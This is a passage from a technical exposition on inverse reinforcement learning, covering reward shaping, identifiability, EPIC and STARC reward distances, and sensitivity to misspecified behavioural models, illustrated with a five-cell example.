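This is the earlier shaping term with $c = -h$. If the next state is random, the expected addition is $c(s)$ minus the discounted expected value of $c(s')$. Along a trajectory $s_0, s_1, s_2, \dots$ the additions over the first $n$ steps come to

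$$[c(s_0) - \gamma c(s_1)] + \gamma[c(s_1) - \gamma c(s_2)] + \dots = c(s_0) - \gamma^n c(s_n)$$

The sum telescopes, because each amount subtracted at one step is added back at the next. With finitely many states, $c$ is bounded, so the last term shrinks to zero as $n$ grows. Every trajectory from $s_0$ therefore gains exactly $c(s_0)$, so the values of all policies shift by the same amount and their ranking stays the same.

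Under reward P, the best policy has values 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 from cells 0 to 4. If $c$ is minus these values, shaping turns P into a reward F ("faults") that is zero for correct steps and negative for mistakes. In cell 2, the reward is −0.81 for staying and about −1.54 for stepping left. An agent with reward F isn't drawn to cell 4 and only dislikes going wrong. But from cell 2, every policy's value is 8.1 lower under F than under P, so policies rank the same under both rewards.

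### What optimal behaviour leaves open

Ng and Russell characterised all the rewards that make a given policy optimal, for rewards that depend only on the state. Let $T_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the observed policy and $T_a$ the matrix when the agent always takes action $a$. The policy's values satisfy $V = R + \gamma T_\pi V$, so $V = (I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1}R$. The policy is optimal exactly when no other action leads, on average, to a more valuable next state:

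$$(T_\pi - T_a)(I - \gamma T_\pi)^{-1} R \geq 0 \quad \text{for every action } a$$

For an agent that steps right from cells 0 to 3 and stays in cell 4, these conditions reduce to four inequalities:

$$R(4) \geq R(3)$$
$$0.9\,R(4) + 0.1\,R(3) \geq R(2)$$
$$0.81\,R(4) + 0.09\,R(3) + 0.1\,R(2) \geq R(1)$$
$$0.729\,R(4) + 0.081\,R(3) + 0.09\,R(2) + 0.1\,R(1) \geq R(0)$$

The inequalities also allow much stranger rewards than P and Q. If the reward is 1 in cell 4 and 0 in cells 0, 1 and 2, it can be anything from −9 to 1 in cell 3. The agent behaves the same way whether it likes cell 3 as much as cell 4 or finds it so unpleasant that crossing it once is barely worthwhile.

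Skalse and Abate give the exact ambiguity for rewards that may also depend on the action and the next state. Assign each state any number $\psi(s)$ as its new optimal value. A new reward $R_2$ has the same optimal actions as $R_1$ if and only if, for some such $\psi$,

$$\mathbb{E}\left[R_2(s,a,S') + \gamma\,\psi(S')\right] \leq \psi(s)$$

with equality for exactly those actions that are optimal under $R_1$. The size of every shortfall is free. The row has 13 combinations of cell and action, of which five are optimal, so the observer learns that eight actions are mistakes but not how bad any of them is. Even this much requires a demonstrator that sometimes takes each of its equally good actions. If it always breaks ties the same way, the observer can mistake a tie for a strict preference.

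The missing sizes matter when judging any plan other than the observed one. Suppose the agent could either settle in cell 3 or take a detour, going to the left end, turning round and walking to cell 4. The detour is worth 5.31 under P and −3.01 under Q, while settling is worth 0 under P and −2.75 under Q. An observer who infers Q when the true reward is P would recommend settling in cell 3, although the detour is better. Skalse and Abate prove that every environment, except one with a single state and two actions, has rewards with the same optimal actions but different rankings of policies.

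### What mistakes reveal

A softmax agent makes cheap mistakes more often than expensive ones. The ratio of two action probabilities in the same state is

$$\frac{\pi(a \mid s)}{\pi(a' \mid s)} = \exp\left(\beta\left[V^*(s,a) - V^*(s,a')\right]\right)$$

so an observer who knows $\beta$ can calculate how much value each mistake loses. The following table does this for waiting one step instead of stepping right, with $\beta = 1$.

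| Cell | Value lost by waiting, under P | Steps right per wait, under P | Value lost by waiting, under Q | Steps right per wait, under Q |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.66 | 1.9 | 0.77 | 2.2 |
| 1 | 0.73 | 2.1 | 0.61 | 1.8 |
| 2 | 0.81 | 2.2 | 0.43 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 0.90 | 2.5 | 0.23 | 1.3 |

An agent attracted to cell 4 becomes more careful as it gets closer, because each delay postpones a nearer reward, whereas an agent fleeing the left end becomes less careful as it moves away, because it has already left the worst cells. Using the trend also avoids the problem of units that affected the Bayesian comparison of P and Q, because multiplying Q by four makes the agent more careful everywhere, but its care still declines from left to right.

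Skalse and Abate prove that, under either softmax choice or maximum causal entropy, two rewards produce the same policy if and only if they differ by potential shaping and a change they call $S'$-redistribution. Redistribution changes the rewards for different outcomes of an action while keeping the action's expected reward the same, so transitions that never happen can have any reward. For example, if an action leads to either of two states with equal probability, a reward of 1 in both cases is equivalent to a reward of 0 in one and 2 in the other.

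Neither change affects the ranking of policies in the observed environment. If the observer doesn't know $\beta$, the reward's scale is also uncertain, but scale doesn't affect the ranking either. So if the demonstrator follows the model, any reward that fits its behaviour perfectly ranks policies in that environment correctly.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, write out the full set of fitting rewards for maximum causal entropy, when the reward depends on the state and action. For any function $v$ of the state, exactly one reward yields the observed policy and has $v$ as its soft value:

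$$R(s,a) = \alpha \log \pi(a \mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

The last two terms are potential shaping, and with $v = 0$ the logarithm of the policy is itself a reward that fits. Counting gives the same answer. The row's 13 combinations of cell and action need 13 rewards, but the action probabilities in each of the five cells must add up to 1, so the policy supplies only eight independent numbers and leaves five free, one for each cell. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends this result to much more general state and action spaces, in problems with a fixed number of steps. In those problems, the reward can also take any value in situations that the agent has zero probability of reaching.

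All of this information comes from mistakes, so a very competent demonstrator reveals little of it. With $\beta = 20$, an agent with reward P would wait in cell 3 about once for every 66 million times it stepped right. In any realistic record it would look exactly optimal, and the observer would again face the much larger ambiguity of the previous model.

### When harmless ambiguity becomes harmful

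The guarantee about rankings applies only to the environment where the observer watched the agent. Rewards P and F show why. An observer could record F as a table with one number for each cell and action, or as a formula, P plus 0.9 times the old value of the next cell minus the old value of the current cell. The two versions are identical in the original row.

Now suppose a new shuttle carries any agent that stays in cell 2 straight to cell 4. Under P, taking the shuttle is worth 9 and walking is worth 8.1. The table still gives a reward of −0.81 for staying in cell 2, so an agent trained on it walks. Under the formula, the reward for staying is $0 + 0.9 \times 10 - 8.1 = 0.9$, because the next cell is now cell 4, so the agent takes the shuttle. Potential shaping leaves the optimal behaviour unchanged under any dynamics if the reward is calculated from the state each action actually leads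 to. The table fails because its reward for each action was calculated under the old dynamics.

Two rewards that differ only by redistribution can favour different behaviour in a new environment, even when they depend on the outcomes of actions. Skalse and Abate describe a grid with a slippery floor, where an agent that tries to go right moves straight right, diagonally up and right, or diagonally down and right, each with probability one third. The other directions work similarly. Suppose reward A gives 1 for any of these rightward moves, while reward B gives −1 for moving straight right and 2 for either diagonal, so both average 1. If both rewards reverse these signs for leftward moves and give 0 for moving straight up or down, they are equivalent on the slippery floor. On a dry floor, where the agent always goes where it intends, A rewards it for going right and B rewards it for going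 left.

Changing the discount factor can also change the ranking. In Skalse and Abate's example, the agent can go from a first state to a last one either directly or through a middle state. They add $0.9X$ to the reward for entering the middle state and subtract $X$ from the reward for leaving it. These changes cancel when $\gamma = 0.9$, but when $\gamma = 0.8$ the detour gains $0.1X$, which can outweigh everything else in the reward because $X$ can be any size.

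Skalse and Abate prove general versions of these examples. If the dynamics change at all, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to have the same optimal policies as the true one under any of the three standard behavioural models. Two rewards can both fit the behaviour and still be as far apart as Skalse and Abate's distance measure allows. The same is true for any change in the discount factor, unless the agent's actions do not affect which state comes next.

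These theorems describe what the data can guarantee in the worst case, and a sensible method may do much better. Few people would propose a reward like B, which is positive for diagonal moves and negative for straight ones. Skalse and Abate note that an observer may get a useful guarantee by assuming that the true reward belongs to a restricted set, such as simple or sparse rewards, and searching only within that set. But an observer couldn't use simplicity to choose between P and Q, and the choice can matter. If someone blocked the way into cell 4, an agent with reward P would have no reason to move, whereas one with reward Q would still walk to cell 3.

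### Observing the agent in several environments

A second environment can remove much of the ambiguity, because a change to the reward that is invisible in one place may show up in another. Cao and colleagues consider two agents with the same reward but different dynamics or discount factors, both following maximum causal entropy. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if the environments are what they call value-distinguishing. This means that the equation

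$$w(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\, w(s') = \tilde w(s) - \tilde\gamma \sum_{s'} \tilde T(s' \mid s,a)\, \tilde w(s')$$

can hold for every state and action only if $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. Each side is a shaping term, one for each environment. As *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) puts the condition, no non-trivial shaping in the first environment may produce the same reward as some shaping in the second.

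The five cells meet this condition if the observer sees one agent with discount factor 0.9 and another with 0.5. For staying put, the equation becomes $0.1\,w(s) = 0.5\,\tilde w(s)$, so $\tilde w = 0.2\,w$. Substituting this into the equation for stepping right gives $0.8\,w(s) = 0.8\,w(s+1)$. $w$ therefore has the same value in every cell, and only a constant remains undetermined.

The condition is hard to check directly in larger problems. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, replace it with an equivalent test. For each action, place the matrices $I - \gamma_1 T^1_a$ and $I - \gamma_2 T^2_a$ side by side, and stack the results for all actions. The observer can recover the reward up to a constant if and only if

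$$\text{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_1} \\ \vdots & \vdots \\ I - \gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I - \gamma_2 T^2_{a_k} \end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

In the row, this matrix has ten columns and needs rank nine. If only the discount factor differs, the test becomes a condition on how much the actions differ in where they lead. Rolland and colleagues point out that the same condition decides whether observing one agent in one environment is enough when the reward is known to depend only on the state. Observing the agent at a second discount factor can therefore replace the assumption that the reward depends only on the state.

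Passing the test doesn't mean the observer can recover the reward accurately from real records. Cao and colleagues warn that the equations may be badly conditioned, so that small errors in the estimated policies become large errors in the reward. In the row, solving the equations involves dividing by the difference between the discount factors. Factors of 0.9 and 0.89 would also pass the test but would magnify errors roughly forty times as much as 0.9 and 0.5.

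Some parts of a reward cannot be inferred from behaviour, however many environments the agent is observed in. Rolland and colleagues prove this for any problem with an exogenous variable, one that changes regardless of what the agent does. Harold Zurcher could have hated snow without this affecting when he replaced an engine, because replacing an engine could not change the weather. Within any one city, a dislike of snow lowers the value of every policy by the same amount. This matters only if someone uses the inferred reward for a decision that does affect how much snow he sees, such as where he should live.

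The two-environment results also assume that the reward depends only on the state and action. This loses nothing within one environment, because the observer can replace the rewards for different outcomes with their average. The assumption matters when environments have different dynamics, because if the agent cares about outcomes, the average reward for the same state and action will differ between them. For example, rewards A and B have identical averages on the slippery floor and opposite averages on the dry floor.

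A known deadline can give an observer the same kind of information as a second environment, because an agent with one step left chooses differently from one with three steps left, even though its reward hasn't changed. Cao and colleagues show that this is sometimes enough to recover the reward up to a constant, if the observer also knows what the agent receives at the end. For example, it is enough if the environment is deterministic, the agent can stay in its starting state and can reach every state within $d$ steps, and the deadline is $d + 1$ steps away. For an agent starting in cell 2, a deadline three steps away is long enough.

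An observer often does not need to recover the reward fully. Rolland and colleagues also give a condition under which any reward that fits two agents will produce an optimal policy in a particular third environment, even if the reward remains ambiguous. This result is useful when the observer already knows where the reward will be used.

### Measuring how far apart two rewards are

An inferred reward will rarely match the true one exactly, even after allowing for harmless differences, so researchers need a measure of how wrong it is. Comparing the numbers directly penalises harmless rescaling and can also miss serious errors. For example, a tiny reward and its negative have nearly equal numbers but rank behaviours in opposite orders. The two best-known measures first convert each reward to a standard form to remove harmless differences, and then compare the results.

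Gleave and colleagues introduced the first, EPIC (Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison), in *Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions*. It requires a chosen distribution over states and another over actions. With $S$, $S'$ and $A$ drawn independently from these, the standard form is

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \mathbb{E}\left[\gamma R(s',A,S') - R(s,A,S') - \gamma R(S,A,S')\right]$$

One way to compare two reward functions is to convert each to a standard form that removes potential shaping. The distance between them is then $\sqrt{(1-\rho)/2}$, where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two standard forms over randomly drawn transitions. Positive scaling does not change the correlation, so the distance ranges from 0 for rewards that differ only in positive scale and shaping to 1 for opposite rewards.

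EPIC doesn't use the dynamics, so an observer can compute it without knowing how the environment works. But it also counts redistribution and differences in transitions that never happen. Two rewards can therefore have a nonzero EPIC distance even if they rank all policies identically. The EPIC distance between P and Q is 0.38 when all cells are equally likely, but this average includes jumps between distant cells that the agent cannot make.

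Skalse, Motwani and colleagues (2023), in *STARC*, define a family of distances that do use the dynamics. One standard form in the family comes from any fixed policy $\pi$:

$$C(R)(s,a,s') = \mathbb{E}_{S' \sim T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\left[R(s,a,S') + \gamma V^\pi(S') - V^\pi(s)\right]$$

The result measures how much better or worse an action is than following $\pi$. If $\pi$ is the observed policy in the row, this step turns P into F. The next step divides each standard form by its size to remove differences in scale, and the last measures the distance between the two scaled forms. Using Euclidean length, and halving the distance so that it lies between 0 and 1, we find that P and Q are about 0.22 apart.

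| | EPIC | STARC |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores potential shaping | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores positive scaling | Yes | Yes |
| Ignores redistribution | No | Yes |
| Needs the dynamics | No | Yes, or samples from them |
| When it is zero | Only if the rankings agree under all dynamics | Exactly when the rankings agree under the given dynamics |

STARC has a close link to regret. Write $J_1(\pi)$ for the value of a policy under the true reward $R_1$ and $J_2(\pi)$ for its value under the inferred reward $R_2$. If the inferred reward ranks $\pi_2$ at least as high as $\pi_1$, then

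$$J_1(\pi_1) - J_1(\pi_2) \leq U \left(\max_\pi J_1(\pi) - \min_\pi J_1(\pi)\right) d(R_1,R_2)$$

for some constant $U$ that doesn't depend on the rewards. The left side is the true value an observer loses by trusting the inferred ranking. The bracket is the whole range of values the agent could have obtained. Skalse and colleagues also prove a matching lower bound: for some pair of policies, the loss is at least another positive constant times the same range and distance. A small STARC distance is therefore both sufficient and necessary for low worst-case regret. The bound covers any two policies, including the best ones for each reward, so it applies to judging a plan as well as to training an agent.

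The constant $U$ can be large, though. In the earlier choice between settling in cell 3 and taking the detour, trusting Q loses 5.31 out of a possible 8.1, or 66 per cent of the range. At a distance of 0.22, a loss this large is possible only if $U$ is at least 3, so the distance itself does not measure the share of value at risk.

EPIC also has a regret bound, which holds for all dynamics but is proportional to the size of the reward values. These can be huge even when the agent's choices make little difference to the reward it receives. Skalse and colleagues prove that EPIC cannot give a bound relative to the range of reward the agent can attain.

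They also tested the measures on 49,152 pairs of rewards in randomly generated environments with 32 states and four actions. The correlation with regret was 0.778 for EPIC and 0.856 for a STARC distance that measures length the same way. Measuring length differently raised the STARC correlation to 0.873. These tests counted regret only between optimal policies, so they provide less evidence about arbitrary policies than the theorem does.

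Estimating the distance is harder in large environments. In Reacher, a simulated robot arm with continuous states, Skalse and colleagues estimated a distance of 0.90 between a reward and a shaped copy of itself, though the true distance was zero. Their estimates were 1.26 for a reward with a second target, 1.38 for a random reward and 1.71 for the negative of the original. The rewards are ranked correctly, so the estimates can help an observer choose between candidates, but they are too inflated for the observer to certify that any one candidate is safe.

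To judge whether a reward will transfer to a new environment, the observer has to compute the STARC distance with that environment's dynamics and discount factor. Rewards A and B show that a distance of zero in the original environment guarantees nothing in the new one.

### Reading value as reward

People often choose things for what they lead to. It is easy to infer, wrongly, that they value those things in themselves, and this error can be very harmful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, who chooses vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. An assistant that assumes she enjoys them will serve more vegetables, even if she would be happier with a healthier ice cream.

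The mistake is to treat a state's value, which includes everything the agent expects to gain later, as the reward for being in it. Marklund and colleagues define a partial version. Apart from scaling and an added constant, the inferred reward is

$$\hat r = (1-\kappa)\, r + \kappa V^*$$

where $\kappa$, between 0 and 1, is the degree of conflation.

The main example has three states. The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. If it tries to move on, it reaches an intermediate state with a small probability $\epsilon$ at each step. The intermediate state gives a reward of $-1$ per step, and the agent can either stay there or go on to a goal that gives a large reward $M$. From the goal it returns to the common state. The agent aims to maximise its average reward per step, so it should always move on.

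With $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/15$, a full cycle lasts 17 steps on average and earns 19, or about 1.1 per step. Relative to the common state, the intermediate state has a value of 16.8 and the goal 18.9. An agent that treats these values as rewards can earn 16.8 per step by staying in the intermediate state, but only about 2.1 per step by completing the cycle. It therefore stays and earns a true reward of −1 per step, the worst possible average.

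A much smaller degree of conflation can have the same effect: with these numbers, any $\kappa$ above about 0.13 is enough. With $M = 1{,}000$ and $\epsilon = 0.001$, the threshold falls to about 0.002. Marklund and colleagues prove that however small the degree of conflation, the agent ends up with the worst policy if $M$ is large enough and $\epsilon$ small enough.

They also show how a learner could make this error. Suppose people compare pairs of single steps from the same state and tend to choose the one that leads to the more valuable next state. If the learner assumes that people consider only immediate rewards, it learns the value function plus a constant, given unlimited comparisons that connect all the states. This result is about choices between options, a common source of data for reward models, and doesn't show that IRL from demonstrations makes the same error. An IRL method that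 correctly models how far ahead the demonstrator plans keeps reward and value separate in its equations, but one that assumes too little foresight has a wrong behavioural model and risks the same error.

Potential shaping also rewards an agent for reaching valuable states, but it avoids this risk because it takes the bonus back. With $h$ as the value function, the shaping term $\gamma h(s') - h(s)$ rewards the agent for moving to a better state but penalises it by $(1-\gamma)h(s)$ for every step it stays in a state with positive value. Treating value as reward removes this penalty, so the agent can collect the bonus repeatedly.

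Marklund and colleagues expect serious harm where good states are hard to revisit and it is easy to stay in an unpleasant state on the way to them. In the five-cell example, the agent can stay in cell 4 forever. Replacing P with its own values of 6.56, 7.29, 8.1, 9 and 10 would leave the best policy unchanged as long as the agent could enter cell 4. If somebody blocked the way in, the agent would settle in cell 3, even if the true reward there was −5.

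## Mathematical results on wrong assumptions about the agent

The results on identifiability assume that the observer knows how the agent turns a reward into behaviour. If this behavioural model is wrong, the observer can fit unlimited data perfectly and still infer the wrong reward. Researchers call this misspecification. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) distinguishes it from statistical misspecification, in which the functions the observer fits are too simple to represent the right answer.

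### Explaining behaviour with a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that an observer cannot infer an agent's behavioural model and reward together from the same data without further assumptions. They describe an agent by a pair $(p, R)$, where $R$ is the reward and the planner $p$ is the behavioural model, a function that turns any reward into a policy. A pair fits an observed policy $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

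Every reward fits, because a planner can ignore the reward and always produce $\pi$. For an agent that steps right from cells 0 to 3 and stays in cell 4, the following pairs all fit:

| Planner | Reward | Advice to someone who wants to help |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the best actions | P | Get the agent to cell 4 |
| Anti-rational: picks the worst actions | −P, which charges 1 in cell 4 | Keep the agent out of cell 4 |
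| Indifferent: follows a fixed habit | 0 everywhere | Nothing matters |
| Greedy: takes the highest immediate reward | 1 for each action the agent takes | Change nothing |

All four pairs predict the same behaviour, so an observer can predict where the agent will go next without choosing between them, but must choose in order to help or harm the agent.

A wrong choice can be very costly. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Everitt and colleagues: whatever policy a helper follows, there is some reward for which its regret is at least half the largest regret possible. One way to see this is to add up a policy's regret under a reward and under its negative:

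$$\text{Reg}(\pi, R) + \text{Reg}(\pi, -R) = \max_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'} - \min_{\pi'} V_R^{\pi'}$$

The earlier detour to the left end and back, for example, is worth 5.31 under P. Its regret is 2.79 under P and 5.31 under −P, which add up to the range of 8.1. A helper that cannot tell P from −P therefore risks a regret of at least half the range, whatever it does.

### Why a preference for simplicity doesn't exclude these pairs

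When too many explanations fit, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a pair by the length of the shortest computer program that outputs it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. Suppose that $(p, R)$ is the simplest pair that fits. Small additions to its program produce the others:

- Running $p$ on $R$ gives the policy $\pi$. Adding "do this whatever the reward" gives the indifferent planner, which can go with a reward of zero.
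- Paying 1 for each action in $\pi$ gives the greedy planner's reward.
- Two minus signs turn $(p, R)$ into $(-p, -R)$, where $-p$ treats every reward as its negative.

Each of these pairs is therefore at most $c$ bits longer than the simplest one, where $c$ is the number of bits needed to write the additions in the chosen programming language.

Watching the agent in more environments doesn't help identify its reward either. The pair $(-p, -R)$ makes the same predictions as $(p, R)$ everywhere, because the two minus signs cancel. A new environment can rule out a particular habit as the explanation, for instance if someone blocks the way into cell 4 and the agent turns back. But the program behind the habit can contain all of $p$ and $R$, and then it also predicts the turn.

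This result alone proves less than the paper's title suggests. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves a pair's probability. If the sensible pair were the simplest and $c$ were ten bits, the prior could still favour it over each degenerate pair by up to about 1,000 to 1. The title's claim also requires the sensible pair to be clearly more complex than the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is, but leave this as a conjecture.

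They argue that a sensible account of a person has to separate mistakes from preferences, and that the policy doesn't contain this separation. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of participants' social security numbers changed how much the participants would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account would have to include how much of each price was a mistake. Judgements of this kind vary between cultures and even within one person. When Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, a puzzle about risky choices, some participants changed their minds.

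This argument is persuasive about people, but less so about a delivery robot whose software contains an explicit planner and reward. The sensible pair may well be the simplest for such a robot, but the negated pair is only two minus signs longer, and more data will not increase that difference.

The main reply to Armstrong and Mindermann's pessimism, which they give themselves, is that a few minimal assumptions about the planner and the reward may be enough to infer the rest from data. People constantly judge one another's goals and mistakes and often agree, so they must share some assumptions of this kind. Armstrong and Mindermann call these assumptions normative because observation alone cannot supply them.

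In the five-cell example, two mild assumptions exclude all three degenerate pairs in the table. They are that the agent does better under its reward than random steps would, and that the reward depends only on the cell. But these assumptions don't single out P. Suppose cell 3 pays 2, cell 4 pays 1, and the agent always overshoots. Its walk from cell 2 is worth 9.9, against about 5.5 for random steps, so this explanation satisfies both assumptions, even though stopping in cell 3 would be worth 18. Mild assumptions can therefore rule out the opposite of the true reward without determining how large the agent's mistakes are, which an observer often needs to know to judge a new plan.

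### What each behavioural model tolerates

Most IRL methods fix the behavioural model in advance, so it matters how wrong that model can be before the inferred reward becomes unreliable. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) derives exact conditions under which the standard models tolerate such errors. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) studies how large the resulting errors in the inferred reward are.

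Let $f$ be the model the observer assumes and $g$ the process that really produces the behaviour. Each turns a reward into a policy. In the 2024 definition, $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to misspecification with $g$ if:

1. whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the distance between $R_1$ and $R_2$ is at most $\epsilon$;
2. whenever $f(R_1) = f(R_2)$, the distance is also at most $\epsilon$;
3. $f$ can explain every policy that $g$ can produce;
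4. $f$ and $g$ are different.

In the first condition, $R_2$ is the true reward and $R_1$ is a reward the observer might infer from the behaviour. The second condition requires the model to work when it is correct. The distance is a STARC distance, and a distance of 1 means that two rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

The 2023 paper uses a stricter standard, under which the observer must be guaranteed to get exactly the right optimal policies or exactly the right ranking of all policies.

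| Assumed model | Other behaviour that still gives the right optimal policies | Other behaviour that still gives the right ranking |
|---|---|---|
| Exact optimality | None | None |
| Softmax choice | Any in which every action is possible and the best actions are the most likely | Softmax choice with a different $\beta$ |
| Maximum causal entropy | No simple description | Maximum causal entropy with a different $\alpha$ |

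The difference between the last two columns matters when someone uses the reward to compare policies. In the earlier example with reward P and $\beta = 1$, a softmax agent in cell 2 stays with probability 0.27 and steps left with probability 0.13. Suppose the real agent swaps these two probabilities. It still takes the best action most often, so an observer who assumes softmax choice identifies that action correctly. But the observer concludes that stepping left is better than staying by $\log(0.27/0.13) = 0.73$, when it is worse by 0.73. This error is harmless if the observer only wants the best policy, but it can reverse a comparison between two suboptimal policies.

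For softmax choice and maximum causal entropy, Skalse and Abate also give a general condition for errors of any size. The assumed model $f$ is $\epsilon$-robust to $g$ exactly when

$$g(R) = f(t(R))$$

for some function $t$ that moves each reward by a distance of at most $\epsilon$. The real agent must behave exactly as the assumed kind of agent would with a slightly different reward. To see why this is necessary, take any true reward $R$. The observer will find some reward that explains $g(R)$ under the assumed model, and robustness requires that reward to be close to $R$. That nearby reward is $t(R)$.

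*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that a reward close to the true one explains the expert's behaviour. When only $\beta$ is wrong, this nearby reward is the true one multiplied by a constant, and the expert's suboptimality grows with the square of the mismatch. Real biases may not satisfy the assumption. For example, a person who looks only two steps ahead may not behave like any far-sighted person with similar goals.

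### A slightly wrong discount factor

In 2023, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would give a nearly correct ranking of policies, but left the question for later work. In 2024, they proved that it might not. If the agent's actions have any effect on where it goes, then with even the smallest error in the discount factor, the inferred reward is not guaranteed to be less than 0.5 from the true one, which is about how far apart two unrelated rewards usually are. The theorem covers all three standard models.

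The five-cell example shows how this can happen. Suppose the agent pursues P optimally with a discount factor of 0.9, but the observer assumes 0.89. Both P and another reward, P′, fit the behaviour. P′ is P with 100 added to every step that begins in cell 0 and 89 subtracted from every step that ends there. These changes cancel with a discount factor of 0.89, because entering cell 0 subtracts 89 and staying there then adds 11 per step, for a discounted total of $0.89 \times 11/0.11 = 89$.

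With the agent's actual discount factor, staying in cell 0 is worth $0.9 \times 11/0.1 = 99$, so entering it brings a net gain of 10. From cell 2, going left and staying in cell 0 is worth 9 under P′, while walking to cell 4 is worth 8.1. A helper who infers P′ and plans with the correct discount factor will take the agent to cell 0, where its true reward is zero. But P′ combined with the observer's wrong discount factor still predicts the original walk perfectly, so the error doesn't hinder an attacker who only wants to know where the agent is going.

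The proof of the theorem also uses potential shaping that cancels only under the wrong discount factor. Adding or subtracting a very large shaping term gives two rewards that both fit the behaviour but rank policies in almost opposite orders. The distance between these rewards is nearly 1, so at least one of them must be at a distance of nearly 0.5 or more from the true reward.

Requiring the reward to depend only on the current cell would exclude P′. Capping the size of rewards wouldn't, because an optimal agent behaves the same way if every reward is divided by 100.

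### Slightly wrong dynamics or a slightly wrong policy

Skalse and Abate prove the same result for wrong dynamics, using redistribution instead of shaping. Suppose an action succeeds 89 per cent of the time but the observer assumes 90 per cent. A reward of −10 for success and 90 for failure averages 0 under the observer's assumption and 1 in reality. Multiplying both rewards by a thousand raises the real average to 1,000 while the assumed average stays at 0. The theorem applies even if the observer is wrong about only one action in one state.

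An observer with a finite record of behaviour will also get the agent's policy slightly wrong. A behavioural model is continuous if small changes in the reward cause only small changes in the policy. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous model can guarantee that a small error in the policy leads to only a small error in the inferred reward. Softmax choice and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, so the result applies to both.

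The simplest example is an agent that is nearly indifferent between outcomes. If we divide P by 1,000, a softmax agent with $\beta = 1$ steps right from cell 2 with probability 0.3336, compared with 0.3333 under the opposite reward. An observer would need millions of recorded choices to tell these agents apart, even though their rewards rank policies in opposite orders.

Considering only rewards of one fixed size doesn't solve this problem, because shaping can make up nearly all of a reward's size without affecting behaviour, and the part that does affect behaviour can still be tiny. However, the theorem doesn't cover an observer who knows that the agent's choices make a substantial difference to the agent, so that the reward is still large after removing the parts that don't affect behaviour.

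### When better behavioural models give better rewards

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022) reach a more hopeful conclusion in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*. In their setting, parameters $\theta$ describe the reward, and the observer picks the values $\tilde\theta$ that make the recorded actions most likely. They measure the error in the reward by the squared distance between $\tilde\theta$ and the true parameters $\theta^*$, and the error in the behavioural model by its Kullback–Leibler divergence from the true policy, which is the average amount by which the model underestimates the log-probability of the agent's actions.

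The first theorem shows that a small error in the behavioural model can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any problem with continuous actions, any behavioural model and any set of recordings, there is a demonstrator whose policy is arbitrarily close to the model in every state and for every reward, and for whom each recorded action is the most likely one, yet the squared error in the inferred reward is more than half of the largest possible.

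In their example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1, and $\theta$ determines which end gives the higher reward. Someone with $\theta$ near 0 prefers low numbers but also greatly overvalues a tiny interval around 1. The interval is so narrow that the person would almost never choose a number in it, so this hardly changes their behaviour overall. But if the only recorded choice is 1, the observer wrongly infers that $\theta$ is near 1. Such a record is extremely unlikely, and Hong and colleagues accept that the construction is also unlikely to arise in practice.

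Their second theorem assumes strong log-concavity. For each state and action, the logarithm of the action's probability must curve downwards as $\theta$ changes, with a curvature of at least some $c > 0$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}\,\|\tilde\theta - \theta^*\|^2 \leq \frac{2}{c}\, D$$

where $D$ is the divergence at the true parameters, averaged over the states the agent visits. The squared error in the reward is therefore at most proportional to the error in the model.

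The argument is short when data are unlimited. The true parameters then predict the data worse than a perfect model would, by exactly $D$. The observer's best-fitting parameters can't predict better than a perfect model, so they improve on the true parameters by at most $D$. If the two sets of parameters are a distance $x$ apart, the curvature makes this improvement at least $cx^2/2$, so $cx^2/2$ cannot exceed $D$.

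The usefulness of this bound depends on $c$. Suppose the observer knows that only cell 4 has a nonzero reward and wants to infer its size, assuming softmax choice with $\beta = 1$. In cell 2, the curvature is 0.31 if the reward is 1, but only about 0.00000006 if it is 20, because the agent then hardly ever makes a mistake. If the observer allows rewards up to 20, the factor $2/c$ is at least 33 million, so the bound can be useless when the demonstrator is competent.

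The log-concavity condition can also fail. Hong and colleagues describe a small grid where going up is best when the parameter is below 4 or above 6, but not in between. As the parameter rises, going up becomes less attractive and then more attractive again, which log-concavity doesn't allow.

They also bound $D$ itself for agents with wrong beliefs about the dynamics or a different discount factor. The bounds shrink in proportion to the mismatch, but they can be very loose. For three actions, rewards of at most 1, and discount factors of 0.9 and 0.89, the bound on $D$ is about 5.5, while even a model that chooses among the actions uniformly at random has a divergence of at most $\log 3$, or about 1.1.

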